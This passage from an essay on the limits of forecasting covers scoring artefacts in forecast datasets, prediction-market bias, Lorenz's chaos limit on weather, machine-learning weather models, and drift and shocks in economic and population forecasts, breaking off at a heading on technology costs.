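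An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Three questions each ask what will be true on a fixed date, and people forecast each one when it opens and again later. The table gives Brier scores, and the last column is the score for always forecasting that question's base rate (50%, 20% and 10%).

| Question | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
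| Is the opposition ahead in the polls? | 0.15 | 0.22 | | | 0.25 |
| Is inflation above 5%? | | 0.08 | 0.14 | | 0.16 |
| Is the country at war? | | | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average of the forecasts | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.095 | 0.090 | |
| Average for the base rate | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.090 | |
| Error removed, compared with the base rate | 40% | 27% | 24% | 0% | |

On every question, the earlier forecast is worse than the later one. The average score still improves from 0.150 at one month to 0.090 at five years, but only because the questions with distant dates are about rarer events. The bottom row accounts for this by measuring how much of a base-rate forecast's error the forecasters removed. They removed 40% at one month and none at five years, so by then they had reached the horizon.

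Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and niplav thinks it probably explains much of the PredictionBook result, though possibly not all of it. Prieto points out that the datasets differ as one would expect if selection were the cause. Accuracy improves with lead time on PredictionBook, where users pick their own questions, and falls in the Good Judgment Project, where outsiders set them. On Metaculus, community members propose most of the questions and everyone can then answer them, and the accuracy trend also lies between the other two. This is weak evidence, because there are only three datasets and the platforms differ in other ways too.

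Some flat or rising curves may not be artefacts. Calendar time can be a poor measure of difficulty. Prieto gives the example of a research project that runs late, where the delay lengthens the forecast without making the findings any harder to predict. Some systems also settle down. As niplav notes, a double pendulum swings chaotically for a while and then hangs still, so its position in an hour is easier to predict than its position in a second. A war or a financial panic may be similar, if people can predict that it will be over in ten years but not what it will look like next month.

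### What late forecasts owe to the calendar

Comparing forecasts on the same question over time removes the problem of selection, but many questions are already settled in practice near the closing date, and forecasters only have to read the news. Friedman and colleagues used the term "lay-ups" for forecasts made in the last two weeks with a probability of at most 5% or at least 95%. A steep improvement in accuracy over the final weeks therefore reflects how quickly people notice events more than how far ahead they can predict them.

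Questions of the form "will this happen by a certain date?" also get easier simply because time passes. Suppose a government has a constant risk of falling that adds up to 30% over a year, and a forecaster knows only this risk. At the start of the year, the right forecast is 30% and the expected Brier score is 0.21. If the government is still standing with 90 days left, the remaining risk is 8.4% and the expected score is 0.077. With 30 days left, the expected score is 0.028. The error has fallen by almost 90%, although the forecaster has learned only that the government has not fallen yet. A chart of raw scores would show accuracy falling sharply with lead time, even though this forecaster never had any skill beyond the base rate.

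### A cleaner test

A good way to test how skill declines is to ask the same people the same questions at several lead times, and compare each set of answers with the base rate for that lead time. Researchers could fix the outcome date and ask repeatedly as it approaches, or ask once about several dates, such as 5, 10 and 25 years from now. In both cases, someone other than the forecasters should choose the questions, and everyone should answer at every lead time so that the mix of people stays the same.

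| Data | Same question at several lead times? | Who chose the questions | Benchmark | Longest lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and colleagues | Yes, three dates per case | Researchers | Base rate at each lead time | 25 years |
| Good Judgment Project chart | Partly, through updates | IARPA | AUC of 0.5 | About 1 year |
| niplav on Metaculus | Yes, but the crowd changes | Mostly users | Coin flip | Almost 4 years |
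| niplav on PredictionBook | Only where several forecasts exist | Users | Coin flip | About 10 years |
| Prieto | No | The forecasters | Base rate for the whole set | Over 4 years |

Tetlock's old forecasts on proliferation and borders come closest in design, despite the rushed answers and the small number of events. The Good Judgment Project has far more forecasts and independent questions, but participants updated only about 1.5 times per question on average, so many of them did not forecast both soon after a question opened and shortly before it closed. Its raw data could probably support a better analysis than the chart, with a base rate for every lead time, but only out to about a year. None of these datasets covers lead times of one to five years well, which is unfortunate because the skill of the best human forecasters might run out in that range.

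### Prediction markets at long lead times

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 70 cents is then a forecast of roughly 70%. According to figures that Kokotajlo collected from Tetlock, markets in the tournament beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20%, but teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15 to 30%. The Good Judgment Project also beat a market inside the intelligence community, whose traders had access to classified information, by 25 to 30%. These figures are averages over short-term questions and do not measure how market accuracy changes with lead time.

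In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) found that prices were reasonably well calibrated when a contract was close to settling, but were biased toward 50% for more distant events. Contracts on likely events were priced too low, and those on unlikely events too high.

Interest rates are enough to produce such a pull. Suppose traders correctly believe an event is 95% likely, and they could earn 4% a year elsewhere while the market pays no interest on their stakes. If the contract settles in a month, buying is worthwhile at any price below about 94.7 cents, so the price should stay close to 95. If it settles in three years, the money is tied up for longer, so buying is worthwhile only below about 84 cents, and betting against the event only above about 96. The price can therefore sit anywhere between 84 and 96 cents without giving anyone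 a reason to correct it, and most of that range is closer to 50 than the correct price of 95. Likewise, the price of an event with a 5% chance can sit anywhere between 4 and 16 cents.

For such a contract, a price of 84 cents raises the expected Brier score from 0.048 to 0.060. This increase comes from poorer calibration, since the traders know as much as before, but on an accuracy curve it would look like a loss of foresight. As long as the distortion leaves contracts with the same settlement date in the right order, it does not change their AUC. Someone who knew the interest rate and had enough settled contracts to learn from could undo much of the distortion.

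## Chaos and the limit of weather forecasts

Forecasters' mistakes are easier to separate from the world's unpredictability in weather than in politics. Weather forecasters know the physics, check their forecasts against the outcome every day, and can simulate the same two weeks many times from slightly different starting points. Their forecasts have also improved greatly, so weather is a good place to look for a limit on lead time that no improvement can overcome, if one exists.

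### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, on average, until they are large. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a famous example, a simple three-equation model of a convecting fluid. He pointed out that slightly different starting states can evolve into considerably different ones, even though the equations contain no randomness.

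Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error e₀. The error grows in proportion to its own size, like a debt at compound interest, so after time t it is

e(t) = e₀ · exp(λt).

The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and the error doubles every ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ. If Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast stays useful until e(t) reaches Δ. Solving for the time gives the predictability horizon:

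T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/e₀).

The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with measurement precision. If errors double every two days (λ is about 0.35 per day), measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about 20 days, because the error must double about ten more times (2¹⁰ is 1,024) to reach the same size. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. Accepting twice the error adds only two days. Halving the growth rate λ would double the horizon, but λ is a property of the system that forecasters can't change.

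The formula holds only while the error is small. Two weather maps picked at random from the same season differ by some typical amount. Once a forecast's error reaches that amount, the error has saturated and the forecast is no better than a random map. Error growth often slows before then, and *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* warns that the formula can heavily underestimate the horizon when the tolerable error is large.

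Estimates of the doubling time for forecast errors vary widely. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found a doubling time of five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, cites experiments in which errors doubled in a day and a half or less. A thousandfold gain in precision would extend forecasts by 50 days in the first case and by at most 15 in the second.

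### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

According to the exponential formula, a forecaster can reach any lead time by measuring precisely enough. In 1969, however, Lorenz argued that even perfect equations and ever better measurements would not get a forecaster past a fixed horizon. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, points out that this limit was the subject of Lorenz's 1972 talk about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas. People usually use the phrase "butterfly effect" for Lorenz's weaker result of 1963.

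The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, which all affect one another. A cyclone a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and the clouds contain eddies. In the talk, Lorenz estimated that errors double in about three days for cyclones, sooner for clouds, and sooner still for the eddies inside them.

Suppose that forecasters can see everything above a certain size perfectly and nothing below it. The unseen eddies soon make the smallest visible ones unpredictable. The forecast errors then spread to eddies twice as large, which takes a little longer, and so on up to the cyclone. The forecast horizon is the sum of these times. If forecasters improve their instruments enough to see eddies half as large, they add one more time to the sum, shorter than any of the others.

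In the standard theory of turbulence, which goes back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, the speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. Its turnover time, which is size divided by speed, is therefore proportional to size to the power 2/3. Each halving of size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the final step up to the largest scale takes a time T₁, the total is

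T₁ · (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = T₁ / (1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 · T₁.

*Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* uses the same scaling to show that the sum stays finite however small the eddies get. If T₁ were five days, the limit would be about 13.5 days. The first five terms make up 90% of the total and the first ten 99%, so forecasters who could already observe eddies a thousandth the size of a cyclone could gain only about three more hours by observing smaller ones.

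The forecast horizon stays finite as the initial error shrinks toward zero and becomes unlimited only when the error is exactly zero, which Palmer calls a singular limit. If Lorenz was right, no real observer could distinguish an atmosphere that follows fixed laws from one with some randomness in it.

#### What is disputed

Whether the series has a finite sum depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small motions, which physicists describe by a slope. In Kolmogorov's theory, the energy at wavenumber k (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) falls as k^(−5/3). If it falls as k^(−3) instead, small eddies are so weak that they turn over no faster than large ones. Every term in the series is then as large as the first, and the sum grows without limit.

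The real atmosphere has both slopes, with energy falling steeply across large weather systems and more gently across smaller motions. In a thesis on turbulence models, Leung found that the steep range substantially dampens the fast error growth Lorenz described. That fast growth may appear only in models that resolve motions of a few kilometres.

The main objection to Lorenz's own model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for the gentler slope, although theory and observation both favour the steeper one for large weather systems. The number of dimensions matters because turbulence models suggest an intrinsic limit to predictability in three dimensions but not in two, as Snyder (2004) notes in *On the predictability of flows with many scales*. *Long range predictability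 of atmospheric flows* (2001) reached the opposite of Lorenz's conclusion for two-dimensional flow. In its calculations, interactions between many motions made the large-scale flow more predictable.

Researchers also disagree about where the damaging errors start. Durran and Gingrich (2014) compared their turbulence model with detailed forecasts of two winter storms, in which the initial errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They concluded that large-scale errors may often be what limits such forecasts. In that case, slightly better measurements of whole weather systems would improve forecasts more than any number of observations of small eddies.

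Lorenz's limit was a conjecture. Palmer wrote in 2024 that no one knew whether it follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of fluids. In his 1972 talk, Lorenz conceded that nobody had even proved that the atmosphere is unstable, though he called the evidence overwhelming.

### A day per decade

Meteorologists usually score forecasts of large-scale weather using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five kilometres up. They correlate the predicted and actual departures of this height from the seasonal normal, so predicting that winter will be cold does not raise the score. They consider a forecast useful if the correlation is above 60%.

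*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) reports that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports that the longest useful forecasts went from 7 days to about 10 in thirty years. Hurricane forecasts improved even faster. The US National Hurricane Center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions had a smaller average error in 2016 than its two-day forecasts had in 1990.

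Bauer and colleagues attribute the progress to better physics in the models, better estimates of the starting state, and running many forecasts at once. Much of the improvement came from new information. The Southern Hemisphere has few ground stations, and for a long time its forecasts were much worse than the Northern Hemisphere's. The gap closed after 1999, when forecasters learned to make full use of satellite data.

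Missing observations in one part of the world can spoil a forecast for another. In February 2014, a six-day forecast for Europe went badly wrong, and meteorologists traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast while holding that region close to what had really happened, the error over Europe fell by about half. The model and the forecasters' reasoning were unchanged, so the improvement came from better information about the Pacific winds.

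Over these decades computing power grew exponentially, while lead time grew steadily by a day per decade. We would expect roughly this pattern from the logarithm in the horizon formula, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the models were also improving.

Forecasters also got better at judging how much to trust a forecast. They now typically run an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The closer together the forecasts stay, the more predictable the weather is. Palmer notes that day-to-day weather is predictable for perhaps two weeks on average, but sometimes for longer or shorter. Forecasters also use the ensemble to estimate probabilities, and aid agencies now send supplies ahead of a disaster when the probability of extreme weather passes a threshold they set in advance.

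### Forecasts from near-perfect data

Meteorologists estimate how much forecasts could still improve by having a model forecast its own output, as Wesselkamp and colleagues did with a population model. They run the weather model twice from almost identical starting states and treat the difference between the two runs as the forecast error.

Zhang and colleagues did this with the operational model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which had a grid spacing of 9 kilometres. They ran ten 20-day simulations from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set of runs, the starting states differed by about as much as the uncertainty in real estimates of the atmosphere's state. In the other, they differed by a tenth of that, which is probably less than the uncertainty any future observing system will achieve.

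Forecasts for the middle latitudes became useless after 10 to 12 days with realistic errors in the starting conditions, and after 14 to 15 days with errors ten times smaller. One forecast started from a near-perfect description of the atmosphere 15 days before a cold spell in northern Europe in early January 2016. It predicted slightly warm weather there and extreme cold across most of the United States, where the weather was normal or slightly warm.

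The gain from better data was therefore three to five days, and further gains looked tiny. Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with an equation that adds Lorenz's small-scale errors to ordinary exponential growth:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the squared error as a share of its maximum. The term αε represents exponential growth, and β is the error that small scales keep adding, however good the starting data are. The factor (1 − ε) slows growth as the error approaches its maximum. The equation has an exact solution, and if β is above zero, the error reaches any given level below the maximum in a finite time, even if it starts at zero.

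The next table shows how many days pass before ε reaches 95%, using invented but plausible values. With α at 0.7 per day, the unsquared error doubles every two days while it is small.

| Initial error (share of maximum, unsquared) | No small-scale errors (β = 0) | With small-scale errors (β = 0.001 per day) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8 days | 10.6 days |
| 1% | 17.4 days | 13.5 days |
| 0.1% | 23.9 days | 13.5 days |
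| Zero | No limit | 13.5 days |

Every tenfold gain in precision would extend forecasts by 6.6 days if there were no small-scale errors. Because of those errors, the first tenfold gain adds about three days and the second only about two hours. The term for these errors, β, is so small that it hardly matters at today's level of precision, so forecasters could not have detected it from past improvement. A forecaster who extrapolated the past gain of a day per decade would expect progress to continue for centuries, when it might last only a few more decades.

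The real results resemble the right-hand column. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's initial error would extend forecasts by about two days. Reducing it to a tenth would extend them by at most five days, whereas the gain would be more than six if errors doubled at a constant rate. Any further reduction might add only hours or even minutes.

These figures depend on the model correctly simulating how errors grow. A pair of runs with an American model on a 3-kilometre grid gave similar error growth, but one pair is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues say that models with finer grids will probably show faster growth at small scales, which would put the limit below two weeks, though they cannot rule out that newly resolved processes would raise it. They also studied only six starting dates in two seasons.

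Žagar and Szunyogh criticised the methods in a comment, partly because of model error. Sun (2020) answered in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* that the objection does not apply to the intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a perfect model. That is correct, but it leaves open how much of the error in real forecasts comes from chaos. Orrell cites work in which model error was the main source of forecast error when researchers measured total energy. If so, forecasters could still gain some accuracy by improving their models, even if their measurements did not improve.

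### AI weather models

In recent years, meteorologists have built forecasting models that learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather between 1979 and 2015. It uses the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier to predict the state six hours ahead, then feeds its predictions back in to forecast days or weeks ahead. Such models run much faster than physics-based ones, and Palmer describes their skill as comparable.

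However, a model can match today's forecasts and still be wrong about the limit. Palmer reports a test by Selz and Craig, who took the differences between two realistic estimates of the atmosphere's state and divided them by 1,000. In physics-based models, small-scale errors then grew very fast, as Lorenz predicted, and the effect was stronger in the finer model. In Pangu-Weather, an AI model, the fast growth did not appear. Palmer's explanation is that real observations always contain large errors at small scales, so the training data contain no examples of what happens when those errors are tiny. A researcher who used such a model to measure the value of near-perfect data would probably overestimate it.

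### The claim of skill beyond 30 days

The most direct recent challenge to the two-week limit came from Vonich and Hakim, who used GraphCast to look for starting states that lead to much better forecasts. They ran a forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere's state, compared it with what really happened, and calculated how each number in the starting state should change to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually extending the forecast. The method requires knowing the weather during the forecast period, so it cannot produce a real forecast.

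They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. At ten days, the adjusted starting states cut the average squared error by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they ran the search with greater numerical precision and over 32 days. Those forecasts stayed above the 60% correlation until day 27.5 and were still detectably better than the ordinary ones at day 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as typical errors in estimating the atmosphere's state.

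Earlier estimates of the limit were lower. Vonich and Hakim cite 15 days from Zhang's group and, from other simulations, 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. They also cite about 23 days for ensemble forecasts, which average out random errors. They suggest that fast-growing errors at small scales may affect large weather systems only weakly. If so, it might matter little that the AI models fail to reproduce those errors.

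The search may have found changes that compensate for GraphCast's own faults. If the new starting states were closer to the truth, they should also improve other models' forecasts. In a single earlier case, the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, they improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts about as much as GraphCast's. In the larger sample, however, Pangu-Weather's improvement peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%. The gap is partly because Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two starting times and lacks some of the variables. Vonich and Hakim nevertheless concluded that the changes corrected a mixture of measurement error and model error.

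*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) accepts the result. In its theoretical interpretation, the 14-day limit applies to predicting the full state of the atmosphere, while some slow, large-scale patterns lose information more gradually and stay predictable for longer. The preprint predicts that similar searches would succeed with other models, but notes that researchers had so far shown the effect only with GraphCast.

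Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens their earlier claim. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 forecasts and again using the known outcome. Over ten days, this cut the error by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting both cut it by 80%, and allowing a different correction to the model on each day cut it by 87%. Large gains in hindsight are therefore poor evidence of errors in the starting data, because adjusting only the model also produces them.

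They then tried to separate the two kinds of error by accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The table shows how much the changed starting states alone reduced the error in forecasts of the 500-hectopascal height.

| Changes accepted | Improvement in GraphCast | Improvement in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Any that helped GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
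| Only those that helped both models | 31% | 21% |

The gain that carries over to a second model is real but much smaller, and even that may partly reflect faults that the two models share. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence for a longer intrinsic limit. They ask where meaningful correction ends and overfitting (matching the details of one outcome without learning anything general) begins.

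The two-week limit for daily weather still stands, largely because its most serious recent test was inconclusive. Even if a suitable starting state exists for every 30-day forecast, forecasters could see further ahead only if they could identify that state when they make the forecast. These searches used information from the following month.

### Averages that outlast the daily weather

The two-week limit is an average for weather in the middle latitudes at a given moment. Small features become unpredictable much sooner, while broad patterns and averages can be predicted further ahead, according to estimates by Zhang and colleagues and by Bauer and colleagues.

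| Subject of the forecast | Approximate limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Winds at scales below 200 km | Less than 3 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Winds at scales below 400 km | Less than 5 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| Winds at scales below 1,000 km | Less than 10 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| High-impact weather events | 1–2 weeks | Bauer and colleagues |
| Large-scale weather patterns | About a month | Bauer and colleagues |
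| Anomalies in the global circulation | About a season | Bauer and colleagues |

Forecasters can also predict the sea temperatures of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, three to four months ahead. These longer forecasts are possible because the ocean, sea ice and land surface change slowly and influence the weather above them. An El Niño can make a wet winter more likely in some regions, but it doesn't help forecasters predict which days it will rain.

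An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose daily winter temperatures in a city vary around their normal value with a standard deviation of 5°C, and that weather five days apart is roughly independent. A 90-day winter then has about 18 independent spells, so the standard deviation of its average temperature is only about 1.2°C (5 divided by the square root of 18). If a warm ocean raises temperatures by 2°C all winter, that is less than half a standard deviation for a single day but about 1.7 standard deviations for the winter's average. A forecaster who knows about the warm ocean can therefore make a useful prediction of the winter's average temperature, but can say very little about the temperature on any particular day.

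Nobody can predict the weather in Paris on a particular day 50 years from now, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the tilt of the Earth determines the seasons. Similarly, the effect of greenhouse gases on average temperature does not depend on today's winds. The starting state hardly matters for climate forecasts at this range, and the main sources of error are the model and drivers such as greenhouse gas emissions. Palmer argues that many climate models represent small-scale processes in a way that contributes to substantial long-term errors. Future emissions, which depend on political and economic decisions, are also uncertain.

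This kind of predictability is less impressive when we judge it against a base rate, because a forecast that July will be warm only repeats the base rate for July. Climate forecasters beat the historical base rate when they can show that a slow driver, such as the ocean or the composition of the air, is moving the average away from its past value. Averaging also helps much less when a series drifts at random, because the chance variations do not cancel out.

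### Planetary orbits

The orbits of the planets are also chaotic, but their errors grow extremely slowly. In astronomers' simulations of the inner planets, errors double roughly every 3.5 million years. By the horizon formula, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would take about 115 million years to grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The chaos is negligible over a few centuries, and astronomers can predict eclipses that far ahead with great confidence.

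Chaotic systems therefore differ widely in how far ahead anyone can forecast them. The same formula gives days for the weather and tens of millions of years for the planets, because λ differs so much. For wars, elections and revolutions, nobody has a model good enough to estimate λ or to tell whether it would be meaningful.

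## Drift and shocks in economies, populations and technologies

Knowledge of the present can lose its value for forecasting even without chaos. Small random changes can build up over the years until a quantity is far from where it started, which is called drift. A single event, such as a revolution or a new disease, can also make a forecast suddenly useless, which is called a shock. Long records of prices, populations and costs are enough to study both roughly, without a working model of society.

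### How far drift and shocks let a forecaster see

The simplest model of drift is a random walk. Each year adds a random change with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, unrelated to the changes before it. Some of the changes cancel out, so the typical error of a "no change" forecast after t years is σ√t rather than σt. It reaches a tolerance Δ after

T = (Δ/σ)² years.

If a quantity typically moves by 2% a year and a planner can tolerate an error of 10%, the forecast is good enough for 25 years. If a forecaster can explain three quarters of each year's variance, σ falls from 2% to 1% and the lead time quadruples to 100 years.

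"Explain" here means that the forecaster knows today three quarters of what will drive the change in year 90. Being able to account for last year's change doesn't help. A forecaster who foresees the next three years perfectly and nothing after that gains exactly three years, whatever the tolerance. Real forecasters are probably more like this second forecaster than the first.

For a series that keeps returning to an average, the forecast error stops growing and the average soon becomes the best forecast. If 30% of today's deviation from the average carries over into the next period, a forecaster explains less than 5% of the variance after little more than one period. If 95% carries over, it takes about 29 periods to fall to that level.

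If shocks that would void a forecast arrive at random at a rate of r per year, the chance that the forecast still holds after T years is exp(−rT). At 2% a year, that chance is one half after 35 years and 14% after 100. A forecaster who foresees half of the shocks faces a rate of 1%, so the chance falls to one half only after 69 years. Planners who need 90% confidence can rely on a forecast for about 5 years at the 2% rate and 11 years at the 1% rate. The rates for separate conditions add up, so a plan that depends on five of them, each failing at 1% a year, has an even chance of being void within 14 years.

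The table compares these rules with the one for chaos. Here s is the probability with which the planner needs the forecast to hold.

| Cause of error | Lead time reached | Gain for a better forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | (1/λ) · ln(Δ/e₀) | Halving the initial error e₀ adds one doubling time |
| Drift | (Δ/σ)² | Halving the unforeseen σ multiplies the lead time by four |
| Shocks | (1/r) · ln(1/s) | Halving the unforeseen r doubles the lead time |

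Drift and shocks therefore reward skill much better than chaos does, provided that the skill extends to events that are still far off.

The shock rate is also hard to measure, because the shocks that matter most are rare. Someone who has watched a system for 30 years without seeing a shock can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 10% a year. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 2% would take 150 years without a shock.

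### Growth and inflation

Economic growth and inflation are good test cases because economists have forecast them for decades and the outcomes are public. Galbraith (1999), in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, estimated how far ahead forecasts remain better than predicting the average. Using models that predicted each series from its own past, he found horizons of about two quarters for growth in gross domestic product (GDP), and of 24 months for inflation in Canada and 40 months in the United States. Past the horizon, his models could do slightly worse than the average because they required estimating more numbers from the same limited data.

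Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, repeated the exercise on 19 American and Canadian series from 1969 to 2004, adding models that drew on up to 229 other economic series. For GDP growth, the best model could cut the squared error of forecasting the average by 5% no further than one quarter ahead, and by 2% no further than two quarters ahead. Other quantities were much easier to forecast. The best models for annual inflation removed at least 10% of the error at 36 months, the longest lead time tested for inflation. The best models for the American trade balance did about as well nearly four years ahead.

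Economists paid little attention to these limits. Galbraith and Tkacz surveyed about eighty published forecasting studies. The typical study of American GDP had forecasts up to eight quarters ahead, and one had forecasts up to 40 quarters ahead.

In *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith tested a similar many-series method against several alternatives, including forecasts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The additional data made growth forecasts more accurate at short lead times but did not increase the maximum lead time.

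Professional forecasters can also use judgment and news that no statistical model contains. Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *The trouble with predictions*, tested the forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics compiles by averaging many professionals' predictions. The data cover the euro area and the G7 countries, mostly from 1996 to 2016. For each country, the researchers started with the current quarter and looked further ahead until the forecasts no longer beat predicting the average outcome by a statistically detectable margin. The median limit for GDP growth was 1.5 quarters by one test and 2 by the other. The figures for single countries are unreliable, since the two tests put Italy's limit at one quarter and at five.

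For inflation the median limit was three quarters, but this overstates how far ahead forecasters could predict. They were forecasting the change in prices from a year earlier, which is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, some of them already known when the forecast is made. After allowing for this, Breitung and Knüppel suggest that forecasters could predict quarterly inflation only for the quarter already under way. They also infer that neither growth nor inflation can be forecast usefully three calendar years ahead, but warn that their sample may be too small to detect slight skill at longer lead times.

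Three quarters is much shorter than the two years or more in the earlier studies, probably because average inflation shifted. The period from 1969 to 2004 includes both the high inflation of the 1970s and the low inflation of the 1990s, so the average for the whole period is a poor forecast for either decade. Any model that starts from the recent level will beat that average for years. Galbraith and Tkacz acknowledge that a shifting average may have exaggerated their inflation horizons, and they expect that models of the *change* in inflation would have shown very short ones. So most of the apparent foresight probably came from knowing the current level, which a "no change" forecast also uses.

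By the late 1990s inflation had stabilized in most of these countries, and the average became a hard forecast to beat. A planner with no forecasting skill could then say roughly what inflation would be in ten years, but only as long as the average stayed the same. The data end before the inflation that followed the pandemic.

### Why forecasters miss recessions

Economists are notorious for failing to predict recessions. Even a very good forecaster would fail in the same way, because GDP growth can be predicted only a short time ahead.

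Suppose annual growth averages 2.5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so that the economy shrinks in about one year in ten. Suppose the best possible forecast a year ahead explains 5% of the variance. The forecasts should then have a standard deviation of only 0.45 points, so nearly all will lie between 1.6% and 3.4%, and essentially none will be negative. A forecaster who predicted a recession in one year out of ten, to match the historical frequency, would have larger errors than one who never predicted a recession.

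Probabilities can convey a little more. In a year that looks one standard deviation worse than usual, this forecaster should raise the chance of a shrinking economy from 11% to 15%, and in a year that looks one standard deviation better, lower it to 7%. These differences are small, and confirming them would take decades of forecasts.

Some recessions also begin with an event outside the economy, such as a war or an oil embargo. Economists can often work out the consequences after such an event, but their models contain no information about when the next one will happen. If recessions arrive at a constant rate of 10% a year, then under the shock formula a forecast of unbroken growth has a 61% chance of holding for five years and a 37% chance of holding for ten.

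Recessions may still be predictable in principle. The many-series models didn't extend the horizon, which is some evidence that published economic statistics don't contain the information needed to do so. Private records, such as those of banks and large firms, might contain more of it.

### Populations

Population forecasts have a far better reputation. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, puts the actual number at 6.06 billion, so the projection was 3.6% too high after about 40 years. The UN's later projections for 2000 were off by 1% to 7%.

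World population was about 2.9 billion in 1958 and more than doubled by 2000, so slow change does not explain the UN forecast's small percentage error. A forecast of no change would have been too low by about half, while the UN misjudged the increase by only about 7%.

The main reason is that most of the people demographers need to count have already been born. The number of 40-year-olds in 20 years will be the number of 20-year-olds today, minus deaths and plus net migration. Few people die between those ages, so the forecaster already knows most of the answer.

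The errors by age fit this explanation. For the major regions of the world, the UN's projections of people aged 15 to 64 were within about 2%. But its 15-year projections for Europe and North America had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people over 80. According to Our World in Data, the UN overestimated birth rates in Europe and underestimated survival in old age. The well-predicted group shrinks as the lead time grows. It starts at age 20 in a 20-year projection and at age 25 in a 25-year projection, because anyone younger had not been born when demographers made the forecast.

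#### Errors for single countries

Forecasts of the world total are more accurate than those for single countries, partly because countries' errors cancel out. For single countries, the average error was just under 5% after 5 years and 17% after 30, and in a few cases the error was over 50%. After 20 years, the average error was 4% for countries with over 100 million people and 19% for those with under a million. The National Research Council attributes this difference partly to forecasters taking more care over large countries.

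These errors grew faster than they would in a random walk, where error is proportional to the square root of time and 5% after 5 years would become about 12% after 30. The actual errors grew almost linearly, by about 2.5 percentage points every 5 years. We would expect this if forecasters got the trend wrong, because overestimating the birth rate by the same amount every year adds errors that never cancel.

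Part of the error in population projections came from the starting figures. Demographers misjudged a country's *current* population by about 3% on average, often because the last census was old. When Nigeria held a census in 1991, its estimated population fell by almost 30%. Errors in the starting population explain at least 60% of the overall bias in 5-year projections, but only about 10% in 30-year projections. Better censuses would therefore mainly improve short forecasts.

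Shocks also made population projections less accurate. Twenty-year projections for sub-Saharan Africa overestimated life expectancy by almost 5 years, and the HIV/AIDS epidemic was probably one of the causes. The Middle East and North Africa had the largest errors of any developing region, almost 25% after 25 years, largely because of unexpected migration. The spread of errors across countries is also consistent with shocks. After 30 years the median error was about 12%, well below the mean of 17%, so a minority of countries with very large errors raised the mean. If every country's population had drifted with the same σ, the mean would have been only about a fifth higher than the median. But some of the gap must come from small countries being more volatile, so the gap alone can't be used to estimate the shock rate.

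Population forecasts for the end of this century are much less certain, because they are mostly about people who have not been born yet. The UN's 2022 revision projected that world population would peak at 10.4 billion in 2086. O'Sullivan's *World population is growing faster than we thought*, written for the advocacy group The Overpopulation Project, notes that this peak was about 15 years earlier and half a billion lower than in the 2019 revision. If three years of new information can move the peak by 15 years, forecasters did not know its date to within a decade.

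### Technology costs

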